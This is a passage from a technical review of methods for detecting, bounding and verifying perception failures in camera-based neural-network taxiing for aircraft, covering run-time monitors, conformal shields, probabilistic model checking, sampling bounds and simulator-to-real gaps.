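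Chakraborty and colleagues also tried switching to GPS whenever the detector raised an alarm. They simulated GPS by adding random errors to the true values, with a standard deviation of 1 for both CTE and HE, and the region of starting positions that led to failure became much smaller. But they drew new errors for each reading, so the errors largely cancel as the aircraft moves. Real GPS errors can persist, and constant errors of that size could keep the aircraft outside Boeing's 1.5 m limit.

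### Disagreement between networks and large errors

Both studies compared their labels with those from simpler methods, one of which flagged every image where the network's estimation error exceeded a threshold. This method flagged some states from which the aircraft recovered easily and missed others where a small error led it off the runway. Changing the threshold changed which states it got wrong but didn't eliminate the mistakes.

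Another method flagged images on which five separately trained copies of the taxiing network disagreed. It missed some failing states, where all five agreed on a wrong estimate, and it flagged some safe states near the middle of the runway.

This is good evidence that neither signal can replace knowing where the aircraft ends up. It is weaker evidence for ranking the detectors, because the comparison only shows maps of flagged states, without recall or accuracy for the alternatives. The maps also use the BRT as the standard, which favors a detector trained on BRT labels.

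### Images that look unfamiliar

Computing BRTs requires a simulator, a controller and a definition of failure, whereas a detector that flags images unlike the training images needs only those images and the trained network.

A well-known example is SCOD, short for Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection, which Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) present in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. It measures how the network's estimates would respond to a small change in each of its adjustable numbers, called weights. This response is the gradient, g. The training images determine some combinations of weights well and leave others almost free. If an estimate depends heavily on the free ones, the training images gave little guidance for that picture. Apart from constants, and for a network with one output, the score is

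score = |g|² − |part of g in the directions that the training images determine|²

The taxiing network in this study has about 11 million weights, so SCOD stores only a compressed summary of the most important directions.

Sharma and colleagues trained the network on clear 9 am images and tested whether SCOD could distinguish them from cloudy, afternoon and evening images. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. Random guessing would give 0.5. SCOD achieved 0.995 and took 18 milliseconds per image. A version that used only the network's last layers achieved 1.000 after rounding and took 7 milliseconds. An ensemble of five networks also achieved 1.000, in 31 milliseconds.

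These scores show that SCOD can recognize a change in light or weather, but they don't show whether the change is dangerous. With the network that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, taxiing failed from similar sets of starting states on clear and overcast mornings. An unfamiliarity detector trained only on clear mornings could flag every overcast morning and stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

Sharma and colleagues also tested more directly whether SCOD's score identifies images with large estimation errors. On images from a whole clear day, it did so very well. But the network was trained only on morning images, so unfamiliar light probably caused most of its errors. Once a network is retrained on all hours and weather, its remaining errors may occur on images similar to its training data. Fremont and colleagues' retrained network still tracked badly at the runway intersection, even though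 its training data included images of it. A detector of unfamiliar images would be unlikely to flag those.

When Chakraborty and colleagues compared SCOD with their map of failing starts, SCOD did better than the ensemble or the error threshold but missed many failures, particularly in the left half of the map. This is consistent with its near-perfect scores in the 2021 tests, which didn't measure whether the aircraft would leave the runway.

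### A guarantee for each run

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) tested a detector for unfamiliar images together with a controller that can stop the aircraft in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Their taxiing network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In one example, rain started 20 seconds into the run, and without the detector all 20 simulated aircraft left the runway.

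The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It was trained on the same clear-morning images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. It uses the size of the reconstruction error to flag them.

To set the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs in varied conditions. They treated the estimates as faulty once the error exceeded 1.3 m in CTE or 7 degrees in HE. From each run with a fault, they kept only the alarm signal at the first faulty moment. The runs are independent of one another, although pictures within a run are not, so this gives a guarantee about whole runs:

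probability of no alarm by the first faulty moment ≤ δ + 1 / (N + 1)

Here δ is a risk level that the developer chooses and N is the number of calibration runs with a fault. This is more useful than recall on single images because it accounts for missing many images in a row.

In 900 test runs, the measured rate of missed faults stayed within the guarantee at every setting. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft went more than the allowed 6 m from the centerline. More than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. The other stops were unnecessary. The estimates in those runs may have been faulty without being dangerous, which is the distinction the BRT labels are meant to capture.

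Even before an alarm, the controller chooses only actions that would still let the aircraft brake to a halt on the runway, provided the estimates have been good so far. The gradual slowdown in Gupta and colleagues' study does not include this precaution, so an alarm near the runway's edge can come too late.

The guarantee assumes that the mix of conditions stays the same after calibration, and lower risk limits require more faulty calibration runs. A 5% limit requires at least 20, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 10,000. More recent work studies the same kind of monitor for other flight tasks, such as vision-based landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026).

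### Allowing only actions that are safe for every likely position

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that returns a set of possible positions rather than sorting images into reliable and unreliable ones. The set is small when the image is clear and larger when it is ambiguous. A filter called a shield then allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

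There are 15 possible states, each a combination of a CTE band and an HE band, and the aircraft can go left, right or straight ahead. Conformal prediction makes the sets large enough to include the true state with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 95%. The shield works as follows:

1. For every state s and action a, calculate risk(s, a), the lowest achievable probability of a failure within the next few steps after taking that action. This assumes that all later estimates are correct.
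2. Allow action a in state s only if risk(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a limit that the developer chooses.
3. When the network returns a set of states, allow only the actions that pass this test in all of them.

Suppose the set contains "near the line" and "far to the left, pointing outward". Turning right is probably acceptable in both states, so the shield allows it. If the set instead contains "far to the left, pointing outward" and "far to the right, pointing outward", the first state requires a right turn and the second a left turn. The shield then allows no action, so the aircraft is stuck.

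The test used a simulated Turtlebot4, a small wheeled robot, on a model taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images from its camera and counted how often each true state led to each set of estimates. From these counts, they calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing on journeys of up to 30 steps. They compared the results with those of an ordinary shield that relies on a single estimate.

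The new shield generally made failures less likely. With 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and was more likely to finish the journey than with the ordinary shield. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it was less likely to finish. Part of the drop in failures at these settings came from journeys that ended early because no action was allowed.

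The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration images resemble those the system will encounter. Scarbro and colleagues placed the robot at random to collect images, but a shielded robot visits some positions more often than others. They suggest recalibrating on images collected with the shield in use, but leave this and a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work.

The 95% coverage applies to each set, not to a whole journey. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 sets would leave out the true state would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. At 99.5% coverage, it would still be 14%. One bad set usually won't cause a failure, but several in a row could. The 99.5% setting is also hard to calibrate with about 825 images, because the cutoff depends on the four or so most extreme ones.

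Even with perfect estimates, the proven limit on the probability of failure is loose. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of a failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For the strictest shield in the test, with λ = 0.1, this limit is 96% over 30 steps. To guarantee a probability below 1% over the same 30 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0003, and the aircraft would probably get stuck more often.

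### False alarms and stopping on an active runway

The test images make false alarms look less common than they would be in service. Gupta and colleagues drew their images evenly from all states, so about a quarter of those at Grant County were failing. An aircraft that usually tracks the line well would produce far fewer. Suppose one image in 1,000 is failing and the detector keeps its Grant County rates:

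| Images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | 1,000 | 915 |
| Safe | 999,000 | About 26,000 |

Only about 3% of the alarms would be real. This estimate is probably too low, since the detector's mistakes cluster near the boundary of the BRT and an aircraft near the centerline is usually far from that boundary. A test on ordinary taxi runs would show the actual percentage. Waiting for ten flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would remove brief false alarms and add a delay of only 0.4 seconds, or 2 m of taxiing.

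How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of stopping. None of these taxiing tests includes other traffic, so a stop always counts as safe. On an active runway, a stopped aircraft obstructs aircraft that are landing or taking off. Sinha and colleagues make the same point with a delivery drone that loses its vision and must not land on a busy road.

If only 3% of alarms are genuine, stopping for every one makes sense only if running off the pavement is more than about 30 times as bad as stopping. That may be true on an empty taxiway but not on a runway with another aircraft on final approach. A fallback for runways therefore needs a way to clear the runway, such as handing control to a pilot or using another sensor to steer to the next exit. The requirement should limit the time taken to clear the runway as well as the distance from the centerline.

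### When the detector fails along with the network

All the detectors tested here use the same camera as the taxiing network, so glare that hides the centerline from the network also hides it from them. They also tend to learn from the same simulator and airports, which is how the yellow lines could mislead the network without triggering an alarm. Similarly, networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong estimate if they were trained on the same images. Rules based on the taxiing network's neuron activity may also fail if a misleading stripe produces the same activity as a real centerline.

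A measured recall of 90% already accounts for blind spots that occur in the test images, but not for new conditions that make both models worse at once. A team that multiplies the network's failure rate at a new airport by the 10% miss rate from previous airports could badly underestimate the risk.

Sources of information other than the camera image help because they fail for different reasons. GPS doesn't depend on the light, and Torfah and colleagues' decision tree doesn't use the image. The tree can't detect an unexpected yellow line, but it can flag clear afternoons as risky even if the image detector hasn't learned to recognize shadows.

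Before deployment, developers can check whether the taxiing network and the detector fail on the same images by leaving one cause of failure, such as misleading side stripes, out of the training data for both. If the network then follows the stripes and the detector raises no alarm, the detector probably won't protect the aircraft from other unfamiliar markings either.

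## Estimating how often the system will still fail

Retraining and detectors reduce failures without eliminating them, so a developer still needs to know how often the aircraft will leave the pavement. A list of counterexamples doesn't show this, because it contains only the failures that a search found. Developers can learn more from two kinds of model that replace part of the system with something easier to analyze. An error-probability model replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each mistake, and a program uses the table to calculate the chance of a failure. An image model keeps the network but replaces the camera with a second network that generates pictures, and a verifier tries to prove that none of those pictures can lead to a failure.

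### Turning 11,108 images into probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues built an error-probability model of Boeing's TaxiNet in 2023. They sorted CTE into five bands and HE into three, ran the network on 11,108 labeled images, and counted how often each true band led to each estimated band. A table of such counts is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for HE:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
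|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 images, and the network estimated its heading correctly in 4,748 of them, so the probability of a correct estimate is 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. Calculated the same way, the probability of mistaking straight for left is 0.304, and of mistaking it for right, 0.021. Cross-track error (CTE) has a similar table. The model's size does not depend on the size of the network, and building it requires no access to the network's internals.

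The network mistook straight headings for left 14 times as often as for right. It recognized 96% of left headings but only 52% of right headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the camera's position may explain this difference.

### Three steps to the edge of the taxiway

The model moves the aircraft in steps:

1. It draws an estimated CTE band and an estimated HE band, using the probabilities for the aircraft's true bands.
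2. A simple controller turns left, turns right or goes straight, depending on the two estimates.
3. Fixed rules give the aircraft's new bands. For example, an aircraft on the centerline that turns right moves one band to the right and now points right.

PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, adds up the probabilities of every path that ends in a failure. A failure means that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or its heading error exceeds 35 degrees.

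An aircraft that starts on the line and points along it needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. In the first, it has to turn right by mistake. The controller does this if the network puts the aircraft on the line but pointing left (0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256), or if it puts the aircraft left of the line and not pointing right (0.010 × 0.979 = 0.010). Together that is 0.266. In the second step the aircraft has to carry on instead of turning back, which has a probability of 0.199, and in the third it has to do so again, with a probability of 0.172. The chance of all three is

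0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091, or 0.9%.

The matching route off the left side has a probability of only about 0.006%. Nearly all the risk comes from the network's poor performance on right headings, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

The paper plots its results as charts, but it also prints the complete model. Calculated from that model, the chance of leaving the taxiway is 0.9% within three steps, 7.9% within 10 and about 21% within 29.

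These figures are a poor prediction for the real aircraft. The model's steps have no specified duration. Its CTE bands are about 3.2 m wide, and an aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 20 degrees off takes nearly two seconds to drift that far, so 29 steps may represent about a minute. The motion is also very coarse. A single mistaken turn moves the aircraft a whole band sideways, whereas under the control law that Cai and colleagues use, a single 2 m estimation error moves it about 0.2 m. The model is more useful for comparing designs or finding the weakest heading than for predicting accidents.

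### How certain is the 0.9%?

The probabilities come from a limited number of images, so they have sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the final result. The calculation is so slow that, with a two-hour limit, they could get intervals for only three steps, the shortest time in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway.

The paper plots these intervals too. A standard approximation from the same counts puts the 95% interval for the 0.9% estimate at roughly 0.80% to 1.04%. FACT's own intervals should be wider, because its method is deliberately conservative. Nearly three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the 1,972 images in which the aircraft points right, so a team that wants a narrower interval should collect more of those.

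FACT's main results also leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never placed an aircraft that was far left of the line to the right of it. With only 398 such images, the true rate of this mistake could still be as high as about 0.75%. Including the unseen mistakes in a small test barely changed the interval.

A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the images are independent samples of what the camera will see in service and the mix of conditions never changes. If the images come mostly from one season, more images from that season will narrow the interval without making it more accurate.

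### A guard that reads the camera again

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard based on activation rules, which are neuron patterns associated with wrong estimates. They extracted the rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. One rule matched 755 of these images, and the network's estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees on all 755. If a new image matches any of the selected rules, the system discards it and reads the camera again.

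Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Keeping only these lowered the average CTE error from 1.185 m to 1.07 m and the average HE error from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees. The guard removed only about a third of the images with a wrong heading band, and 840 of the 1,983 images it discarded had the right band.

Even so, the printed models show a clear benefit:

| Steps | Leaves the taxiway, no guard | Leaves the taxiway, with guard | Turns too far, no guard | Turns too far, with guard |
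|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% | 26% | 13% |

The system switches to a safe state if too many images in a row fail the check. Each image has a 0.179 probability of failing, so if images were independent, the probability of three failures in a row would be 0.179³, or about 0.6%. The published model allows ten failures in a row, which would have a probability of about three in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore report that the system almost never switches to the safe state.

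But consecutive images are not independent. At 25 images a second, ten readings cover only 2 m of pavement, so a shadow that spoils the first image will be in almost the same place in the tenth. A runway intersection can spoil images for many seconds. Suppose that after one failed image, the next also fails 95% of the time. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.179 × 0.95², or 16%, and the chance of ten is 11%. The system would often give up, and reading the camera again would help little.

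Waiting longer between readings would give more varied images, but the aircraft would keep rolling. At one image a second, it would travel about 45 m between the first and tenth readings. The published model avoids this problem only because its aircraft stands still until an image passes.

The failure probabilities also depend on whether errors are independent from one image to the next. If a shadow makes the network report "pointing left" on every image along some stretch, the controller keeps turning right. The chance of a failure is then close to the chance of meeting such a stretch, and it can't be calculated by multiplying separate probabilities for each step. Measuring how long these stretches last requires recorded taxi runs with the images kept in order.

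### Separate tables for bright and dark images

One remedy is to give each lasting condition its own table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for lighting, using the bright and dark halves of Boeing's image set. A scenario is a fixed number of steps under one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark lighting. For each starting state, PRISM calculates the chance of failing during the scenario and the chance of ending it safely in each of the other states.

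The failure probabilities of consecutive scenarios can then be combined. The chance of failing in either of two scenarios is the chance of failing in the first, plus the chance of completing the first safely and then failing in the second. To calculate the latter, the chance of reaching each safe state at the end of the first scenario is multiplied by the chance of failing from that state in the second, and the results are added up.

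The paper's small example has two states. In one scenario, an aircraft in state 1 fails with a probability of 0.2, stays in state 1 with 0.6 and moves to state 2 with 0.2. From state 2 it fails with a probability of 0.1. Over two scenarios, an aircraft that starts in state 1 therefore fails with a probability of

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

For taxiing, the study joined two scenarios to make 40 steps. The table gives the worst-case probability of a failure when the aircraft starts in the stated position at least 90% of the time:

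| Light | On the line, pointing along it | Within one band of the line, any heading | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Light drawn again at each step | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The last row gives the result of putting all the images into one table. The accuracies for bright, dark and combined images imply that about 57% of the images are dark. The 30.7% risk is close to the average over many trips with that mix, but it is far too high for a bright morning and far too low for a dark one. An operator who taxied only in bright light would face about a tenth of that risk.

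This 30.7% is also lower than the roughly 59% that the 2023 model gives for either kind of failure over 40 steps. This is probably because the earlier model draws the CTE and HE estimates separately, as if the two errors were independent, while the newer one counts them together, though the models may also differ in other ways. The choice of model changed the estimate by a factor of almost two, much more than the roughly 13% either way that comes from the limited number of images.

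The order of conditions is often unknown in advance, so the study also gives a rule for any order. Suppose every type of scenario fails with a probability of at most ε whenever the start meets some condition, and the aircraft that survive meet that condition again. Then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In the two-state example, the condition is that neither state has a probability above 70%. The paper gives ε as 0.15, but starting with a 70% probability of state 1 gives a failure probability of 0.17. With ε set to 0.17, the upper limit on the probability of failure over two scenarios is 31%, and the exact probability for that start is 30%. The limit is valid but rises quickly, to 61% over five scenarios.

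Preparing the taxiing scenarios took 80 seconds, and joining them takes almost no time. The same method could treat an intersection or a stretch with a visible shadow as a separate scenario, using a table made only from images taken there. This would partly address the independence problem, although images within a scenario would still be treated as independent. It would also require enough images for all 15 states in each condition, and images of the rarest conditions are the hardest to collect.

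### Sampling whole runs instead of images

A developer with a simulator can avoid assumptions about consecutive images by sampling whole runs. The runs must be independent, but the images within a run can depend on each other in any way. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolbox that calculates how many samples such an estimate needs. The paper presents it mainly for single networks, but the mathematics also applies to a complete system that contains one.

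SAVER scores each sample by its signed distance from an allowed set, with negative scores inside the set and positive scores outside. For taxiing, the score could be the aircraft's largest distance from the centerline during a run, minus the limit. This is the robustness value of the strict requirement with its sign reversed.

The toolbox offers two calculations. One estimates the whole distribution of scores. To get every estimated failure rate within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − β, it needs

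N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²) runs.

This bound holds for all limits at once. With 4,000 runs and 95% confidence, ε is 2.1 percentage points, so the same runs would estimate the failure rate for 1.5 m, 2 m, 10 m and any other limit to within 2.1 points. Choosing a single limit beforehand reduces the margin of error to about 1.5 points when the failure rate is near one half.

The other calculation uses only the worst run. With confidence 1 − β, at least a share 1 − Δ of future runs will stray no farther than the worst of

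N ≥ (1.58 / Δ) · (ln(1/β) + 1) runs.

A share of 99.9% and a confidence of 99.9% require 12,510 runs, or 104 hours of simulated taxiing at 30 seconds per run. Estimating the whole distribution to within 0.1 percentage points requires 3.8 million runs. When only one number is in question, 6,905 runs are enough, because the chance that N runs all miss the worst 0.1% of outcomes is 0.999ᴺ, which falls below 0.1% at that point.

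The drawback is that one extreme run determines the result. In Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' example with very erratic inputs, the worst of 12,510 samples gave a limit of about 16,200, while a larger sample put the 99.9% limit at about 770. If one taxiing run in the sample ended 30 m from the line, the method would guarantee only that 99.9% of runs stay within 30 m.

Sampling also becomes impractical for very rare failures. Showing with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about 6.9 million runs without a failure, or six and a half years of simulated taxiing. The result would hold only for the mix of weather, light and starting positions in those runs.

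### Proving safety for every generated image

Verification with an image model doesn't require knowing how often each condition occurs. Besides the aircraft's CTE and HE, the generator has a few extra inputs that represent everything else that can change in the picture. The verifier considers every value of these inputs within a chosen range at every step, so the proof also covers a condition that lasts for the whole run, if the generator can draw it. However, the proof doesn't give a failure rate, so proving 65% of the starting cells safe doesn't mean that 65% of trips are safe.

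For their taxiing proofs, Katz and colleagues divided starting positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells and let the generator's two extra inputs vary between −0.8 and 0.8. Their original generator was too complex to verify, so they trained a simpler one to imitate it for the proofs. Geng and colleagues' 2025 model dropped the extra inputs, which makes proofs easier but leaves out changes in light.

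Akinwande and colleagues restored the variation in September 2026 with what they call a stochastic world model. The aircraft's state determines the layout of the picture, and the extra inputs rescale and shift its brightness and contrast near the end of the calculation. They compared their model with the earlier ones on 1,002 taxiing images:

| Image model | Adjustable numbers | Typical pixel error (black 0, white 1) | Structural similarity (1 is identical) |
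|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' original generator, trained again | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Their simplified generator | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |

The simplified generator was trained on the test images and the world models were not, so the world models' real advantage is probably larger than the table shows.

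The best world model still has a typical error of 0.032, which is larger than the pixel changes of up to 0.021 that Rober and colleagues used to steer an aircraft off the runway. A generated picture can therefore score well for similarity and still lead to a different steering command. Rober and colleagues chose their patterns deliberately, so this comparison doesn't mean the proofs are wrong. The difference between the network's estimates on the real and generated pictures would be a better measure than similarity, and Akinwande and colleagues also plot these estimates.

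The paper specifies a physical quantity for the extra inputs only in a color version of the emergency-braking task, where it is the height of the sun. It doesn't name one for the taxiing images, so a proof with the taxiing model would be harder to translate into weather or light. The design may also have trouble with the aircraft's shadow, which moves with the sun even when the aircraft's state stays the same.

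### What the newest proofs cover

Akinwande and colleagues' proofs all concern emergency braking, in which a car must stop before reaching an obstacle. Their complete result for the grayscale version uses an older generator whose four extra inputs vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. If the generator was trained on a much wider range of these inputs, as is common, the images covered by the proof hardly vary.

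The researchers used their own world model to verify the color version, which nobody had verified before. After 550 hours on graphics processors, they had proved 4,677 of 10,000 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825 were unresolved, including 1,822 they had not yet analyzed.

To get this result, they replaced the benchmark's vision network with a simpler one. In a separate test, the simple network allowed 120 proofs in 10 hours but misjudged the distance by 0.38 m on average. The benchmark's type of network was off by only 0.17 m but allowed only 10 proofs. A developer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore get a less accurate one.

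*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* also includes Katz and colleagues' taxiing system as a set of 60 problems. The task in each is to determine whether the network's output stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula over a small range of states and extra inputs. If it does, an engineer can analyze the aircraft's motion using the formula and the margin instead of the network. The competition doesn't include that analysis, so solving all 60 problems would not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

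Verifiers also have bugs. Across the competition's main set of problems, the organizers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the program that came fourth and one for the winner. A developer who relies on a proof should check it with a second verifier.

Even a correct proof covers only the generated pictures, not real camera images. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects the generated pictures to real ones, and that they trained and tested their models only on simulated images. One way to narrow this gap would be to measure how much the network's estimates differ between matching real and generated pictures, then repeat the proof, allowing errors of that size at every step. Lin and colleagues' maps already allow for bounded errors in CTE and HE, so a method for this exists. The measured bound would still have to hold at places like the runway intersection,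 where the largest differences are likely to cluster.

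## What simulator results show about real aircraft and certification

Boeing has tried automated taxiing on a real aircraft, but its public account contains no measurements to compare with the simulator results. In spring 2025, a single-engine Cessna Caravan taxied back and forth on a runway at NASA's Ames Research Center in California while the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls.

### The Caravan trials

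Boeing (2025) describes a test of two systems. "Digital taxi" gives the crew their taxiing instructions as text and maps. In the test, engineers in a trailer transcribed the instructions from air traffic control and sent them to the aircraft. "Auto taxi" uses these instructions and sensor data to steer the aircraft. The crew confirmed each instruction and then either taxied by hand or switched on auto taxi, so only some of the runs tested automatic steering.

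Boeing's article mentions sensors and "advanced systems" but no neural network. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, describes the system as based on machine learning and says the trials were part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). When Boeing and EASA announced the project, Boeing described a perception subsystem that detects and classifies objects and markings, and a control subsystem that operates the nosewheel steering, thrust and brakes while a pilot oversees it. The system is intended to do much more than track a centerline. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper*, it would receive a taxi clearance by radio, read it back, plan a route and watch for obstacles.

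TaxiNet turns a picture directly into two numbers, so the system in Boeing's article may be quite different. Its failure rate could be far lower than TaxiNet's or no better, and the article contains no evidence either way.

The conditions were also easy. Boeing calls the NASA site "pristine" and says the team re-created normal airport activity digitally. This simulated activity tests the handling of instructions, but the camera presumably still saw an empty, clean runway.

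The article doesn't give the number of runs, the time of day, the weather, the aircraft's distance from the centerline or how often a pilot took over. According to the article, Boeing was still analyzing the data to see whether everything had worked as designed. Even 50 automatic runs without a takeover would have been compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

### A badly trained network with monitors around it

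An earlier demonstration from the same DARPA program as TaxiNet used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to a project page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a conference paper, describes the demonstration, and Cofer's slides, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), explain the design.

Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, starts from the assumption that nobody can yet show that the network is safe. The network therefore steers, and simpler programs that engineers can verify by established methods check where the aircraft is. Three of them estimate the cross-track error (CTE):

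- The GPS monitor adds up the sideways velocity that GPS reports. It is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor looks for the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It is the last resort.

A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training images, and the system uses it to decide when to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

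The order of preference makes sense because adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s moves the estimated position by 1.5 m in 30 seconds. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² does the same in about 17 seconds, and the position error grows faster over time.

The vision monitor periodically resets the GPS position to stop the drift. If edge detection also mistakes a side stripe for the centerline, the reset passes that mistake on to the GPS monitor, and two sources that should fail independently are then wrong together. The slides don't cover this weakness. A developer could guard against it by rejecting any reset that moves the position farther than GPS drift could account for.

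A contingency manager uses the best available estimate to choose whether the aircraft continues at normal speed, slows down or stops. The choice depends on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts that distance to a quarter. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

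For the demonstration, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and, according to the slides, kept the aircraft safe.

The slides don't report the number of runs, offsets or false alarms, or whether the aircraft was real or simulated. The settings, a training set and a clock time, look like simulator settings. The demonstration shows that the design can catch a network that fails in unfamiliar light, but it doesn't measure how reliably it does so.

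Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and a safe backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because a monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is heading for the edge of the pavement, while the network has to steer to within a meter or two.

### From rendered pictures to real ones

Fremont, Julian, Chakraborty and their colleagues all tested on rendered pictures, so their results can't show how much worse (or better) the same networks would do with a real camera. Some conditions at real airports have a rough equivalent in the simulator studies:

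| Condition at an airport | Closest simulated test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wet pavement | Fremont and colleagues varied the rain in X-Plane | Real puddles may reflect light differently |
| Glare from a low sun | He and colleagues changed brightness and contrast | Glare washes out one part of the picture |
| Worn paint | Julian and colleagues' attack faded the edge lines | Paint wears off in patches |
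| Snow | Fremont and colleagues' intersection hid the markings | Snow can also hide the edge of the pavement |
| Dirt on the lens | He and colleagues added a black square of 10 pixels | Real dirt is blurred and may cover more |
| Construction markings | Chakraborty and Bansal's aircraft followed a side stripe | The old centerline may now be the wrong line to follow |

The last row describes a different kind of problem, because every simulator study defines the painted centerline as correct. During construction, a network that tracks the old line perfectly could steer the aircraft into a closed area, and CTE would not capture this error.

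The gap can also come from how the camera is installed. If the real camera points 1 degree farther to one side than the simulated one, every picture looks much as if the aircraft had turned by 1 degree, which acts like a constant heading bias. Under the control law that Cai and colleagues use, the aircraft then settles 0.59 m from the line. A misalignment of just over 2.5 degrees would violate Boeing's 1.5 m requirement, even if the network made no mistakes on rendered pictures.

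A direct way to measure the gap is to compare pairs of pictures:

1. Taxi a real aircraft along the runway and record the camera's pictures together with an accurate position and heading from another instrument.
2. Render a picture for each recorded position, with the same time of day and weather.
3. Run the network on both pictures and subtract one estimate from the other.
4. Plot the differences along the runway and look for stretches where they stay on one side.

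The fourth step matters more than the average size of the errors. A network could make errors of the same average size on both sets of pictures and still track much worse with a real camera, because only errors that alternate between sides largely cancel.

The comparison requires an accurate reference position. If the instrument that supplies the true position is off by 0.5 m, the test can't detect a gap smaller than that. Differences between the two estimates don't depend directly on the reference, but an error in the reference position makes the simulator render the wrong view.

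Rendered images can also make a network look worse than it is. Real pavement has cracks, joints and stains that a network might learn to use where the paint is hidden, and X-Plane may not draw them. The ways a network fails in simulation are therefore more likely to carry over to real aircraft than how often it fails. A visible side stripe could quite plausibly mislead a similar network at a real airport, but there is no good reason to expect this to happen as often as it does in simulation.

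### Two measurements from landing systems

Research on camera-based landing includes two checks that the taxiing studies lack. The first compares how a network processes images from different sources. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate points on a runway in images from two simulators and two sources of satellite pictures. They broke down the network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns. Some, such as those that respond to runway edges, behaved the same way in all four sources. Others depended on the source and seemed to reflect properties such as color or haze.

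The network's final layer put almost all its weight on the patterns that didn't depend on the source. This is encouraging, because a network that relied on the look of one simulator could score well in that simulator and fail elsewhere. The researchers also built a monitor that checks whether a new image contains enough useful patterns. It uses 34 of the 512 patterns and reached an AUROC of 0.96 (guessing gives 0.5), but this test used an artificial dataset.

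Researchers could do the same for taxiing with a mix of X-Plane images and real footage. Using several simulators without real footage would give weaker evidence, since they may all omit the same things.

The second check, described by Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapts a method that GPS receivers use to reject faulty satellite signals. A network locates known points on the runway, such as its corners. Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra measurements let the system check whether the corners fit the known shape of the runway, and it rejects estimates that don't fit.

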